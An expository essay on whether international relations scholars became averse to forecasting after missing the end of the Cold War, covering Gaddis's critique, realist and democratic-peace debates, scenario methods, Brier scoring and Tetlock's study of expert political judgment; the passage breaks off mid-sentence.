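# Forecasting aversion in international relations, from the end of the Cold War to AI timelines

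## What the field expected before 1989, and what counts as a forecast

International relations (IR), which most universities treat as part of political science, is the study of why states fight, form alliances, trade and build institutions. The subject got its first professorial chair in 1919, at Aberystwyth in Wales. In *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, Kitchen (2010) calls the end of the Cold War arguably the most important event for the discipline since then, and writes that academics in the field "almost universally failed to predict it". A common account holds that this failure made IR scholars distrust claims about the future, and that their distrust later affected how they responded to arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasting aversion means a reluctance to make, publish or believe claims about future events. Whether IR has it is an open question.

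Journal editors, peer reviewers and the panels that award grants could enforce such a reluctance. When an author sends a manuscript to a journal such as *International Security* or *International Studies Quarterly*, an editor reads it and either rejects it or sends it to two or three other scholars. They review it anonymously, usually without knowing the author's name, and recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. The editor then decides. Academic jobs and promotions depend heavily on getting through this process. Journals rarely publish the reviewers' reports, so a reviewer who recommended rejecting a paper because it contained a forecast would leave almost no public trace. This makes it hard either to document an aversion to forecasting or to rule one out.

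### Three endings

"The end of the Cold War" is shorthand for three events. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union wound down first. Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader from 1985, signed a treaty with Ronald Reagan on December 8, 1987 that eliminated a class of land-based missiles, and a year later he announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces. Communist rule in Eastern Europe fell in 1989. The Solidarity movement won Poland's partly free election in June, the Berlin Wall opened on November 9, and by the end of December the communist parties of Czechoslovakia and Romania had also lost power, all without Soviet troops intervening. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August, republic after republic declared independence, and the union ceased to exist in December.

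A scholar could have foreseen one of these and missed the others. J. David Singer, a pioneer of the statistical study of war, argued in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* that anticipating the demise of the Soviet state required knowledge of Soviet domestic life, while anticipating the end of the armed rivalry also required an understanding of world politics and of how the two connect.

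### What scholars expected

The dominant theory in IR in the 1980s was structural realism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It starts from the fact that no government stands above states, so each has to look after its own security. How dangerous that is depends largely on the number of great powers. When there are several, each relies on allies who may desert it or drag it into their quarrels, and states can easily misjudge who will side with whom. Two great powers watch each other and rely mainly on their own strength. Waltz concluded that a bipolar world, with two great powers, is more stable than a multipolar one, and in particular less likely to fall into a major war.

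Strictly read, this claim covers only what happens while there are two great powers, so the collapse of one does not refute it. But it gave nobody a reason to expect that one would give up its position voluntarily. Lebow (1994) makes roughly this complaint in *The long peace, the end of the cold war, and the failure of realism*. Realist theories of the international system dealt with the long absence of war between the superpowers and with the world that came afterwards. Realists who look inside states tried to explain the Soviet retreat in between, but only after the fact. Lebow was a critic of realism, but Waltz's own later writing does little to undercut him. Waltz's *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) argues that bipolarity endures in an altered form even after the Soviet Union's dissolution, because Russia still takes care of itself and no new great powers have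 yet emerged.

Specialists on the Soviet Union did no better. Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, found that most of them, with one or two exceptions, saw plenty of problems in the Soviet Union of the 1980s but still concluded that the system was likely to endure. Singer's recollection is harsher. He remembers an American consensus that the country was a totalitarian monolith bent on expansion, nuclear strategists who found it easy to assume that the contest would continue, and West European scholars who were less dogmatic because they had more contact with Soviet colleagues. He calls these generalizations impressionistic, and he was a participant with grievances, so his account is no substitute for a survey.

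Singer also admits that the scholars with the most rigorous methods, his own camp, had mostly never looked. They were searching for regularities across many states and a century or more of wars, and few of them worked on Soviet foreign policy. He suspected that a count of articles in the quantitative journals would support this, but he did not do one. He had himself thought for years about studying how armed rivalries wind down, but never did. So "failed to predict" covers both people who expected the Soviet Union to last and people who had no expectation on record, and only the first group made a forecasting error in the ordinary sense.

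John Lewis Gaddis, a prominent historian of the Cold War, did try to forecast how it might end. He wrote an essay on the question in the summer of 1987, and *The Atlantic* published it that November, two years before the Berlin Wall opened. He later reprinted it almost unchanged as *How the Cold War Might End: An Exercise in Faulty Prediction* (Gaddis 1992), adding a running commentary on why it had turned out so wrong. He wrote that historians are mostly wise to avoid predicting, but that those who do predict ought to keep track of the results, which economists and political scientists too often fail to do. His complaint that people forecast freely and never check doesn't fit well with the idea that the discipline was reluctant to forecast in the first place. The wider mood shows in *Time*'s *Will The Cold War Fade Away?*, an article from the Gorbachev years that invited readers to picture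 a world without the Cold War "just as a mind game".

### The few who came close

The forecasters most cited by later writers worked outside IR. According to *re: collapse* (Sanderson, 1995), a message to a scholars' mailing list, the American sociologist Randall Collins wrote an essay around 1980 predicting that the Soviet empire would collapse because it had overextended itself. The essay came out in 1986 as a book chapter, *The future decline of the Russian Empire*. In it Collins measures a state's power by whether its borders expand or shrink over long periods, and attributes that power to the government's ability to apply more force than a rival can at any point inside its borders.

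Collins based his argument on a theory he drew from about three thousand years of border changes. Large, rich states grow at the expense of small, poor ones, and their advantage accumulates. States at the edge of a densely settled region tend to expand, while those in the middle, with enemies on several sides, tend to break up. Eventually two large blocs face each other, and either one wins or both exhaust themselves. A state that expands too far from its economic base spends its resources on moving and supplying armies, and loses wars on distant frontiers. The defeats and military costs then cause it to lose legitimacy at home. Collins thought the Soviet Union was in this position. The other half of the mechanism, according to the publisher's description of his later book *Macrohistory* (Stanford University Press), is that revolutions start at the top, from the state's fiscal strains, and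 not from popular discontent.

Collins therefore predicted the outcome correctly and proposed a cause. He could hardly have predicted the date, because in his theory each round of the process takes 30 to 50 years. Sanderson accepted that the prediction was correct but thought it might have been luck, because he was not convinced that overextension caused the state's collapse. Another message in the same archive, *On collapse of USSR*, says that the specialists on Soviet affairs all thought Collins was "nuts". This is hearsay, but if it is true, experts dismissed his forecast a decade before the events of 1989 could have led them to distrust forecasting.

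Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, historian and playwright who had been exiled to Siberia, was more specific. His essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* appeared in the West in 1970. According to Kirkus Reviews (1970), he predicted that a protracted war with China by 1975 or 1980 would finally bring down the Soviet Union. Amalrik expected the war to pull the main Soviet forces to the Far East. Germany would then reunite, Moscow would lose its Eastern European empire, nationalist movements would grow in the Soviet republics and the union would disintegrate. Book World's *New Notes from Underground* (1970) noted that he saw Russia's upheavals of 1905 and 1917 as precedents. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was struck by how often Amalrik admitted that he might be mistaken.

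Germany did reunite, the Soviet Union lost its empire, and nationalism in the republics helped to break up the union. But the war with China never came, and the Soviet state was still intact when the year in the title had passed. Singer came closer on the date than on the events, and later noted, with some irony, that he had picked the right year. In his fictional scenario, written in 1986, the United States fires a nuclear missile at an East German city in October 1988. The Soviets decline to retaliate, American voters throw out the administration, and the rivalry quickly winds down.

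Other Western academics openly discussed a Soviet collapse. The theme of a 1985 conference in Geneva was "Post-Soviet Russia". Singer and several colleagues declined their invitations because the Unification Church, the "Moonies", had sponsored the event and ardent cold warriors were taking part. Singer's decision had nothing to do with a dislike of forecasts. After reading the four volumes the conference produced, he wrote that he owed the organizers an apology.

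### Kinds of prediction, and how to score them

Readers often disagree about whether somebody "predicted" the collapse. The New Statesman credits the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) with predicting the end of the Soviet Union. Singer cites the same book as a brave prediction that went wrong, because Kennedy expected the Soviet empire to continue as a heavily armed superpower. Forecasters try to state their claims precisely in advance to avoid such disagreements.

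A point prediction is a claim that a specified event will happen by a specified time. One of Singer's examples was that French troops would leave Rwanda before the next session of the UN General Assembly, which anyone could check once the session opened. A conditional prediction is a claim that Y will follow if X happens, and it leaves open whether X will happen. George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the policy of containing Soviet power, made a famous one in 1947. He wrote that if anything ever disrupted the unity of the Communist Party, Soviet Russia might turn overnight from one of the strongest societies into one of the weakest. Goodby, also a diplomat, finds this strikingly close to what happened in 1991, though Kennan did not say when the collapse would come, or whether it would. Singer thought conditional predictions were more useful to governments, which mostly want to know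 what will happen if they act.

Explaining an event means showing how it came about, which Singer considered harder than predicting it. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well enough for practical use but was wrong about why they moved. A scholar can therefore rank explanation above prediction on principle, rather than in reaction to the failure to foresee the events of 1989. *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists political scientists, along with economists and psychologists, among those who regularly praise testable predictions. In practice, "prediction" in that sense often means checking a theory's implications against data about the past, which doesn't require anyone to say what will happen next year.

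Most serious forecasts today come as probabilities. The contrast is with what *Large predictions in history* (2013) terms a determinate prediction, one that rests on some basis for thinking the outcome necessary or inevitable. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 80 percent likely, about 80 percent occur. The Brier score measures accuracy. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result; then average over all the forecasts:

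Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.8² = 0.64 if the event does not happen and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a person can get that score without knowing anything by answering 0.5 to every question. If half the events happen, that person is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is a poor guide to skill.

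One missed event, even one as large as the upheaval of 1989, cannot show that a person or a discipline judges probabilities badly. Suppose an analyst in 1987 had put the chance of a Soviet breakup by the end of 1991 at 5 percent. She would have scored 0.9025, close to the worst possible. But if she had given 5 percent to each of twenty comparable upheavals and exactly one had occurred, her calibration would have been perfect and her average score an excellent 0.0475. Showing poor judgment of probabilities would take many numerical forecasts, and the formula cannot score the kind of expectations that Cox and Singer describe.

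The same vocabulary applies to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, for example a 50 percent chance of AGI by a given year. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which could in principle last anywhere from weeks to decades. The word also refers to the speed of that change. A dated timeline is close to a point prediction, while claims about takeoff are often conditional, such as the claim that progress will speed up if AI systems can do AI research.

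### The account as four links

The common account is a causal chain, and it can break at any of these links:

1. The failure happened. IR scholars missed the events of 1989–91, and the miss reflected poor forecasting in general, something the psychologist Philip Tetlock later tested by scoring experts' probabilities.
2. It made gatekeepers wary. Gaddis turned the failure into a charge against IR theory in 1992, but an argument in print is some way from a change in what editors, reviewers and grant panels accept. If they were just as cool towards forecasts before 1989, the failure did not cause it.
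3. The wariness shaped how IR received arguments about AI timelines and takeoff. Scholars might also neglect or reject those arguments because they doubt the technical premises, or because they work on other things.
4. Forecasting tournaments, contests that score people's probabilities for defined events, have changed the field's attitude, or have failed to. An aversion that rested on a belief that nobody can forecast politics ought to weaken once some people demonstrably can.

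## The argument over what the failure proved

By 1992, it was well known that the field of IR had failed to foresee the events of 1989–91. In *International relations theory and the end of the Cold War* (1992), an article in *International Security*, Gaddis argued that this failure counted against the whole attempt to study world politics as a science.

### Gaddis's charge

Gaddis began with the view that good theories predict, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking and Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) is the founding text of postwar realism. IR theorists had wanted to build a science that could anticipate events, so he thought it fair to judge them by that ambition. The end of the Cold War was a good test because it changed the international system itself, and forecasts that give no warning of a change that large are of doubtful use.

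His sharpest criticism, as Ray and Russett (1996) note in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, was for North Americans with a social-scientific agenda. He divided the theorists into three groups, and had a reason to expect forecasts from each:

- Behaviouralists generalize only from what they can observe and count, such as wars, alliances and arms spending. They look for regularities, and a regularity that held in the past is of little use unless it also holds next year. Gaddis took Singer's writings as the most representative.
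- Structuralists explain what states do by something nobody can observe directly, above all the distribution of power. Waltz is the best known. If structure constrains leaders whatever they happen to want, a theorist who knows the structure should be able to say roughly what they will do.
- Evolutionists look for a direction in history, such as cycles in which great powers rise and fall, or a gradual spread of democracy. Anyone who claims to know where a trend is going has already said something about the future.

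Gaddis found that none of the three had come close. He concluded that scientific IR forecasts no better than history, judgment and intuition, the old-fashioned methods it was meant to replace. In Kitchen's summary of his diagnosis, theorists had copied a deterministic picture of science while scientists were coming to accept unpredictability. Gaddis wanted theorists to update their science rather than abandon it, and to use every available tool, including those of historians and novelists, when they tried to anticipate events.

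The end of the Cold War had surprised Gaddis too. *Simplicissimus*, Stephanson's critical essay on Gaddis's career, traces his disenchantment with IR theory partly to his own failure. In his book *The Long Peace*, Gaddis had celebrated the stability of the Cold War just as it was ending.

Gaddis's charge contains two claims, the first better supported than the second. The first, that scientific methods forecast no better than traditional ones, is true of this event because nearly everyone failed to predict it. But a single question that nearly everyone gets wrong can't be used to rank the people who answered it. To support the second claim, that the scientific method caused the failure, Gaddis would have needed evidence that people using other methods did better.

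Gaddis could have cited the political scientist John Mueller, who told the annual convention of the International Studies Association in March 1986 that the superpower contest might be "on the verge of terminal improvement". Mueller said that Moscow had strong incentives to drop its commitment to worldwide revolution, and that doing so could eventually end the Cold War. Ray and Russett, who defend scientific IR, concede that he relied more on wisdom, intuition and a practical sense of costs and benefits than on any explicit theory. His forecast supports Gaddis's argument, but only weakly, because it is a single case and was hedged.

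### Who else missed it, and why

Singer thought Gaddis's explanation "fundamentally flawed" because many people besides the theorists had failed to foresee the end of the Cold War. He thought the American intelligence agencies had done worst, given their money and their mission. Most of their East European experts had little training in scientific methods. A colleague at the CIA once phoned him to recruit a new PhD in world politics and stressed that the job required no quantitative skills because it was a "policy position". Western journalists picked up the official line soon after arriving in a country. As far as Singer knew, general historians, including Gaddis, did no better. In *The New Cold War History* (1998), Gaddis later offered an explanation for his own profession's failure. He wrote that until the end of the 1980s, historians of the Cold War were writing while it was still going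 on and could not know how it would end.

Singer's list weakens the second claim, because if spies, reporters and historians also failed, something other than regression analysis must have misled them. But the list also shows that the newer methods did "no better than the old methods", which was the first claim. Singer counters that rigorous researchers would have noticed first if they had been looking at the Soviet Union, but this is impossible to check.

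Singer also objected to sorting scholars into three groups. The behavioural label describes a method, the structural label a level of analysis, and the evolutionary label a view about how much the past matters, so a scholar can belong to all three groups, as Singer said he did.

In *International Security* in 1993, Ted Hopf asked why so few people had studied the conditions under which Moscow might give up. In Kitchen's summary, he blamed the theories less than the sociology of the discipline, which kept scholars from asking the right questions. Western scholars in the 1980s argued instead over whether the United States was in decline and how stable the international system was. Hopf's criticism is deeper than Gaddis's in one respect, because replacing a bad theory with a better one won't help if nobody applies the new one to the question.

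Singer cites Hopf and adds an account of the incentives. Foundations, war colleges and government agencies funded and quoted scholars who shared the conventional view of the Soviet threat. Young researchers needed doctorates, fellowships and publications in mainstream journals, and he says all three rewarded conformity. Singer is hostile to the gatekeepers he describes and gives no figures. Still, his account covers the years before 1989, and he accuses them of discouraging dissent about the Soviet Union, which left scholars free to forecast as long as they predicted more of the same.

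Cox shifted the argument from IR to Western specialists on the Soviet system. Kitchen takes this to imply that poor information was more at fault than poor theory. Cox's later article doesn't fit that summary well. In it, Cox traces the specialists' mistake to their elaborate and varied theories of the Soviet Union as a living alternative to market capitalism. They already knew about the country's problems, and their theories were about one country, not world politics. Cox also concluded that few analysts could have predicted the events, which makes the failure more excusable but also weaker evidence about anyone's competence.

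### Realism's failure or everyone's

Lebow argued more narrowly, in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, that the event was evidence against realism in particular. Several realists had studied what happens when a leading power declines, and they expected a high risk of war, since a declining state may prefer to fight while it can still win. Moscow instead let its empire go. Lebow also argued that the democratic industrial countries had built a community whose members no longer prepare for war with one another. In his account, fear of anarchy, the lack of any government above states, had led them to change the conditions that realists treat as fixed.

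Two objections limit this. The first is that realists were not alone in failing. *Adapting International Relations Theory to the End of the Cold War*, a review essay, finds that almost all the approaches popular in the 1980s could explain gradual change but not revolutionary change. Kenneth Oye raised the second objection in a volume that Lebow co-edited, arguing that realism is too loosely specified for the end of the Cold War, or any other sequence of events, to test it. That would protect realism from refutation, but a theory that fits whatever happens can't forecast anything.

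William Wohlforth gave the most developed realist answer in 1994–95, as an explanation after the event. He argued that Soviet leaders saw their power slipping relative to the West's and cut their commitments to match. He admitted that realist theories are indeterminate and look strong only when compared with rivals that are at least as indeterminate and explain less. In *No one loves a realist explanation* (2011), a retrospective on his own work, he judged that realist explanations had stood up to the new evidence, even though nearly everyone writing on the subject dismissed them.

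His more lasting contribution was about what one case can prove. In *Reality Check*, Wohlforth (1998) sorted the debate into three camps. Some scholars thought the end of the Cold War undermined the field's entire research agenda, others that it should shift the balance between theories, and others that it had little or no relevance to theory. He found that new documents from Soviet archives could not settle the debate because scholars rarely said what evidence would count for or against their views. He compared the study of 1989 to the study of storms. Meteorologists analyse extreme weather to compare their models and find the limits of forecasting, and they don't conclude from each unforeseen storm that their field has failed.

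### How much one surprise can tell

A simple calculation shows why failing to predict one event is weak evidence against a theory. Counting from 1949, the Cold War went forty years without ending before 1989. Suppose theory A puts the chance of its ending in any year at 2 percent, and theory B puts it at 6 percent. Every January, both theories imply that the Cold War will probably last the year, so neither would have "predicted" the end in the ordinary sense, even though B makes it three times as likely.

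The quiet years favour A. The chance of forty of them in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.446, if A is right, and 0.94⁴⁰, or about 0.084, if B is right:

0.98⁴⁰ ÷ 0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 5.3

Then the event happens, and B had given it three times the probability that A had (0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3). Taking the whole record together means dividing the first number by the second:

5.3 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.8

The whole record still favours A by about 1.8 to 1, even though the event was less likely under A. One ending in 41 years is a rate of about 2.4 percent a year, which is closer to A's figure than to B's. If the end had come after 26 or fewer quiet years, the record would favour B. The margin is small enough that someone who started undecided between the two theories should end up only about 64 percent confident in A.

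Under theory C, the Cold War cannot end this way at all. C gives each of the forty quiet years through 1988 a probability of 1, so by the end of that year it leads A by about 2.2 to 1. In 1989 the Cold War ends in a way to which C gave a probability of zero. The probability of the whole record is the product of the yearly probabilities, so under C it is now zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A more cautious version of C, with a chance of 0.1 percent a year, would trail A by about 9 to 1, but later evidence could reverse that.

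It is unclear whether anyone in IR held theory C. In *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in July 1992, Gaddis wrote that a superpower had voluntarily given up power despite theorists' insistence "that this could never happen". If theorists did insist on that, 1989 refuted them, whatever their earlier successes. Lebow came close to the same reading when he called the preservation of territory realism's most fundamental tenet. But Waltz's theory, strictly read, doesn't forbid a great power to retreat, and Oye complained that realism forbids hardly anything. The event refuted any version of realism that ruled out such a retreat, but it is hard to say whether it counts against a version that rules out almost nothing.

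The calculation assumes that each theory keeps the same probability every year, but a good forecaster would revise it. Suppose an analyst agreed with A until Gorbachev took office in 1985 and then raised her probability to 20 percent a year. Her forecasts make what happened about 4.4 times as likely as A's do, even counting the four years in which nothing happened. This example is closer to Singer's complaint that American elites were unmoved by the initiatives of 1985 and 1986. He considered the rise of Gorbachev and his foreign minister the clearest sign of change. However, the 20 percent figure is very easy to choose in hindsight.

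### Predictions that start with "if"

Ray and Russett valued prediction because an author can't adjust a prediction to fit an outcome that is still unknown. But they denied that theorists have to make unconditional statements about what will happen, which they called prophecies, such as "World War III will begin at 2 p.m. on 11 October 1997". They argued that scientific predictions are conditional, and that by this standard IR had not failed completely.

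Their evidence was the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight one another. It implies that tension should fall if the autocratic side in a confrontation becomes more democratic. Russett had applied the idea to the Soviet Union in a 1981 textbook written with Harvey Starr, where he warned that liberalization could revive separatist movements among the Soviet nationalities and break up "the world's last great colonial empire". Gaddis himself had asked in print in 1987 whether the spread of democracy to the Soviet Union might end the Cold War, and remarked that stranger things had happened.

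The Soviet Union eventually met the condition. On the Polity III scale, which rates the democratic features of a state's institutions from 0 to 10, it scored 0 in 1986, 5 in 1989 and 7 in 1991. But part of the thaw came before most of the democratization, which fits the theory less well. The missile treaty and the troop cuts came in 1987 and 1988, when the country had only begun to open up. In 1988 Freedom House, which uses scales from 1 (best) to 7, still gave it a 6 for political rights and a 5 for civil liberties.

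An anonymous reviewer of Ray and Russett's article also asked how their claim differed from Wohlforth's. Wohlforth says that a state in decline may retrench peacefully, which Ray and Russett dismiss as hindsight. They say that a liberalizing state will get on better with its rivals, and call this conditional prediction. They printed the reviewer's question in a footnote and answered that most realists had expected the Cold War to end violently, that the loss of Soviet power arguably came after it was over, and that Russett had made his claim years before 1989, while Wohlforth made his afterwards. The footnote is a rare public record of peer review on this subject. The reviewer was questioning whether Ray and Russett had really made a prediction, not objecting to predictions, and the *British Journal of Political Science* published the article.

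Wohlforth noted that this was the only claim of predictive success by IR theorists. He agreed with Ray and Russett that a theorist has to get the process right as well as the outcome, since many analysts had foreseen an end to the Cold War, some of them through a hot war. Checking the process takes historical research into causes, both for their prediction and for anyone's explanation.

Ray and Russett also predicted that if Russia turned back towards autocracy, its relations with the United States would suffer. Both have since happened. Realists would say that they expected trouble too, but for other reasons, which is again Wohlforth's point about process.

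Singer preferred conditional predictions because they were useful to governments. He had worked with colleagues on early-warning indicators, which predict trouble so that officials can prevent it. If officials succeed, the trouble never happens, and a scorer who looks only at outcomes would mark the warning as a false alarm.

A conditional forecast cannot be tested if its condition is not met. In 1990 the realist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would return to instability after the Cold War. Western and Central Europe stayed at peace, and many readers counted the forecast as a failure. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast (2023) defends it by pointing to the first footnote of Mearsheimer's article, where Mearsheimer assumed that NATO, the Western military alliance, would dissolve. NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast "was actually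 quite accurate", but that goes too far, because NATO's survival left the forecast untested. A forecaster can avoid this problem by also giving a probability for the condition.

### Scenarios in place of predictions

Steven Bernstein, Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber took the pessimistic argument furthest in *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. They argued that physicists can often isolate a few stable forces, but that in world politics many causes act at once, accidents can change the course of events, and people learn from the past and change their behavior. Even a true generalization about states therefore gives only the odds across many cases, which isn't enough for a point prediction about the next one. Scholars who later counted predictions in IR journals took the article as their starting point.

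The four thought evolutionary biology was a better model than physics. Biologists understand selection and mutation well and can explain how a species came about, but they don't forecast which species will appear next. The four also had a low opinion of IR's generalizations. *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and colleagues 2007), a later version of the argument, argued that five decades of well-funded work had produced very little that anyone could use with confidence. It gave two examples of the most robust findings, that neighbours are more likely to fight each other and that weak states are less likely to attack strong ones, and called them close to trivial.

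Their alternative is to write scenarios, which are several different stories of how the future might unfold, each with its causes spelled out. Stein, Lebow and Weber had already tried this with eleven others. Stein, Barnett and colleagues (1998), in *Five scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian relationship in 2002*, list seven steps:

1. Identify the driving forces.
2. Specify what is already determined.
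3. Identify the critical uncertainties.
4. Write scenarios with a clear plot.
5. Extract early indicators for each, so that observers can tell which one is under way.
6. Consider what each scenario implies.
7. List the "wild cards", unlikely events that would change everything.

The group had completed only the first four steps, and not in order. They chose four questions with two answers each: would there be violence, would there be a negotiated agreement, would the Palestinians control more territory than in 1997, and would they have independence or only autonomy? Of the sixteen possible combinations, the group struck out the eight without violence, because nobody could see how any outcome would come about without significant violence. They struck out three more as close to impossible, such as a negotiated settlement that gave the Palestinians a state but no further land, which left five.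 The two-state solution had quick and strong support at the first meeting, but confidence in it fell markedly once members had to spell out how it would come about.

The authors insisted that this was not a forecasting tournament and that they had no interest in point predictions. But they expected to be wrong in places and wanted to find out where, so they promised regular reports in *Security Studies* to keep themselves from misremembering what they had said. Benjamin Frankel, one of the fourteen, edited the journal.

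Events since then give a rough test. By 2002 there was severe violence, no final agreement and no Palestinian state, which is close to one of the five combinations that had survived. By ruling out the peaceful half of the table, the group had in effect made a good forecast. Other parts of the exercise did less well. The territorial question allowed only for the 1997 position or an improvement on it, but in the spring of 2002 the Israeli army reoccupied most of the West Bank's cities. In one storyline, a Labor government under Ehud Barak would start a process that led to two states. Barak won in 1999, but the talks failed in 2000 and an uprising followed. The storyline also assumed a comfortable majority in parliament and no large rise in violence, so the group could fairly say that its conditions had not been met. A scenario with enough conditions is almost as hard to refute as the realism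 that Oye complained about. The storylines also had no probabilities attached, so they cannot be given a Brier score.

### Who wanted to stop forecasting

Singer concluded that scholars should forecast better, with more rigorous methods and more attention to the incentives that distort judgment. He thought the failure had prolonged the arms race by at least half a decade. Ray and Russett wanted conditional predictions, and Bernstein and his co-authors wanted scenarios. All of them wanted scholars to keep making claims about the future.

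The scenario argument comes closest to forecasting aversion, because it is an argument against making the kind of claim that is easiest to check. Political scientists have continued to use scenarios for purposes other than prediction. A blog post on the method (Oxford University Press, 2016) states that the point of scenarios in political science is "not to predict what will happen". A referee who accepted this would have a principled reason to reject a dated forecast while welcoming other work on the future.

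None of the main participants appears to have concluded that the field should stop forecasting. Gaddis thought historians were mostly wise to avoid it, but he became more open to it in IR. By February 1995 he was discussing a simulation of the Cold War with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who forecast political decisions with a mathematical model and ran a company that sold such forecasts. The simulation showed how a system that had looked robust for decades could suddenly break down when one side came round to the other's point of view. In an email that Ray and Russett quote, Gaddis called this an important advance that was "getting closer to how historians think".

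Scholars who rejected the scientific study of politics on philosophical grounds had the best reason to give up on prediction. Their movement was under way before the Cold War's unexpected end. *The Third Debate*, Yosef Lapid's survey of the movement, appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 1989 and dealt with the philosophy of science. If editors and reviewers later absorbed a distrust of prediction from this movement, the end of the Cold War may have strengthened that distrust but did not create it.

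Other scholars kept forecasting. *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* (2004) reviews a set of articles, published after the Berlin Wall fell, that forecast where the new international system was heading. *International Security* published several such forecasts. Mearsheimer's gloomy one came out in the summer of 1990, and Stephen Van Evera's *Primed for Peace*, which predicted the opposite, followed that winter. In the fall of 1993, less than a year after Gaddis's attack, the journal published Waltz's essay on the emerging structure of world politics.

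## How accurate political experts proved when scored

Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts because of a ferocious debate between American liberals and conservatives over how to deal with the Soviet Union, which he recalls in the Edge interview *How to Win at Forecasting*. Neither camp expected the reforms that Gorbachev began after 1985, but both readily explained them afterward. Tetlock wanted people to commit to numerical forecasts beforehand. He ran his first small exercises before Gorbachev came to power, followed the outcomes of later, larger ones until 2003, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book is the best evidence on whether experts who missed the end of the Cold War were also poor forecasters in general.

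### The questions and the scoring

The 284 participants worked in jobs that involved some forecasting. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* lists economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Jason Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience. Tetlock promised them anonymity because many were wary of having their names attached to a score.

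A typical question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it, and economic growth could be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, so 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

Sources disagree about how many forecasts the study produced. Cato Unbound gives about 28,000, *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000, and a review of *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Dan Gardner, 2015) gives 82,361. The largest figure almost certainly counts every probability, while the smaller ones count questions answered. At three probabilities per question, 82,361 comes to about 27,450 answers, or nearly a hundred per expert. The gap between 28,000 and 29,000 looks like loose rounding. Many experts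 answered the same questions, so none of these figures counts separate events.

Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so no forecaster can change it. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

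### What the scores showed

The experts narrowly beat chance, defined as giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Tetlock compared that strategy to a chimpanzee throwing darts. About 15 percent of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they considered certain did not. In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his university's business magazine, Tetlock called overconfidence the book's major finding. When experts were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time.

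A person can be that overconfident, know a good deal, and still score no better than somebody who knows nothing. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out to be yes. She always says either 90 percent or 10 percent, and she is on the right side 70 percent of the time. Her discrimination is 0.04, but so is her calibration error, and the two cancel out:

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

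She would have scored the same by answering 50 percent every time. If she had said 70 and 30 percent instead, she would have scored 0.21. A score near chance can therefore come from ignorance or from knowledge stated with too much confidence.

Undergraduates at Berkeley, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts, though Jason Collins points out that commentary on Tetlock's book rarely mentions this. Tetlock also asked the experts about regions and subjects outside their own, and specialists forecast little better than experts from other fields. Years of experience made no difference. Simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past would continue, did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did much better still.

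The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison with random guessing was unfair to the experts. Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as an economy growing a millionfold in a year. On easier questions, they would have beaten chance by a wider margin. The objection doesn't explain why simple extrapolation beat them on the same questions. The study's conditions are a better excuse, because the experts were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that the 2005 study gave nobody an incentive to do their best.

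Accuracy also fell the further ahead experts had to predict, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. Most questions concerned events one to five years ahead. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that at five years it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than random guessing, and that those who managed it did no better than simple extrapolation.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

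The best predictor of accuracy was how a person reasoned. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs from foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus about the fox that knows many things and the hedgehog that knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one large idea to every subject and like settled answers. Foxes distrust large ideas, piece together evidence that may conflict, and change their minds more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs could be socialists, free-marketeers or environmental pessimists, so the gap did not show that one ideology was more accurate than the others.

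The two also differed in how they responded to surprises. Tetlock asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These answers imply, by Bayes' rule, how far an expert should revise her opinion afterwards. Take an expert who is 80 percent confident in her view. She thinks an outcome is 90 percent likely if she is right and 30 percent likely if her rivals are. The outcome doesn't happen. Her confidence should then fall to

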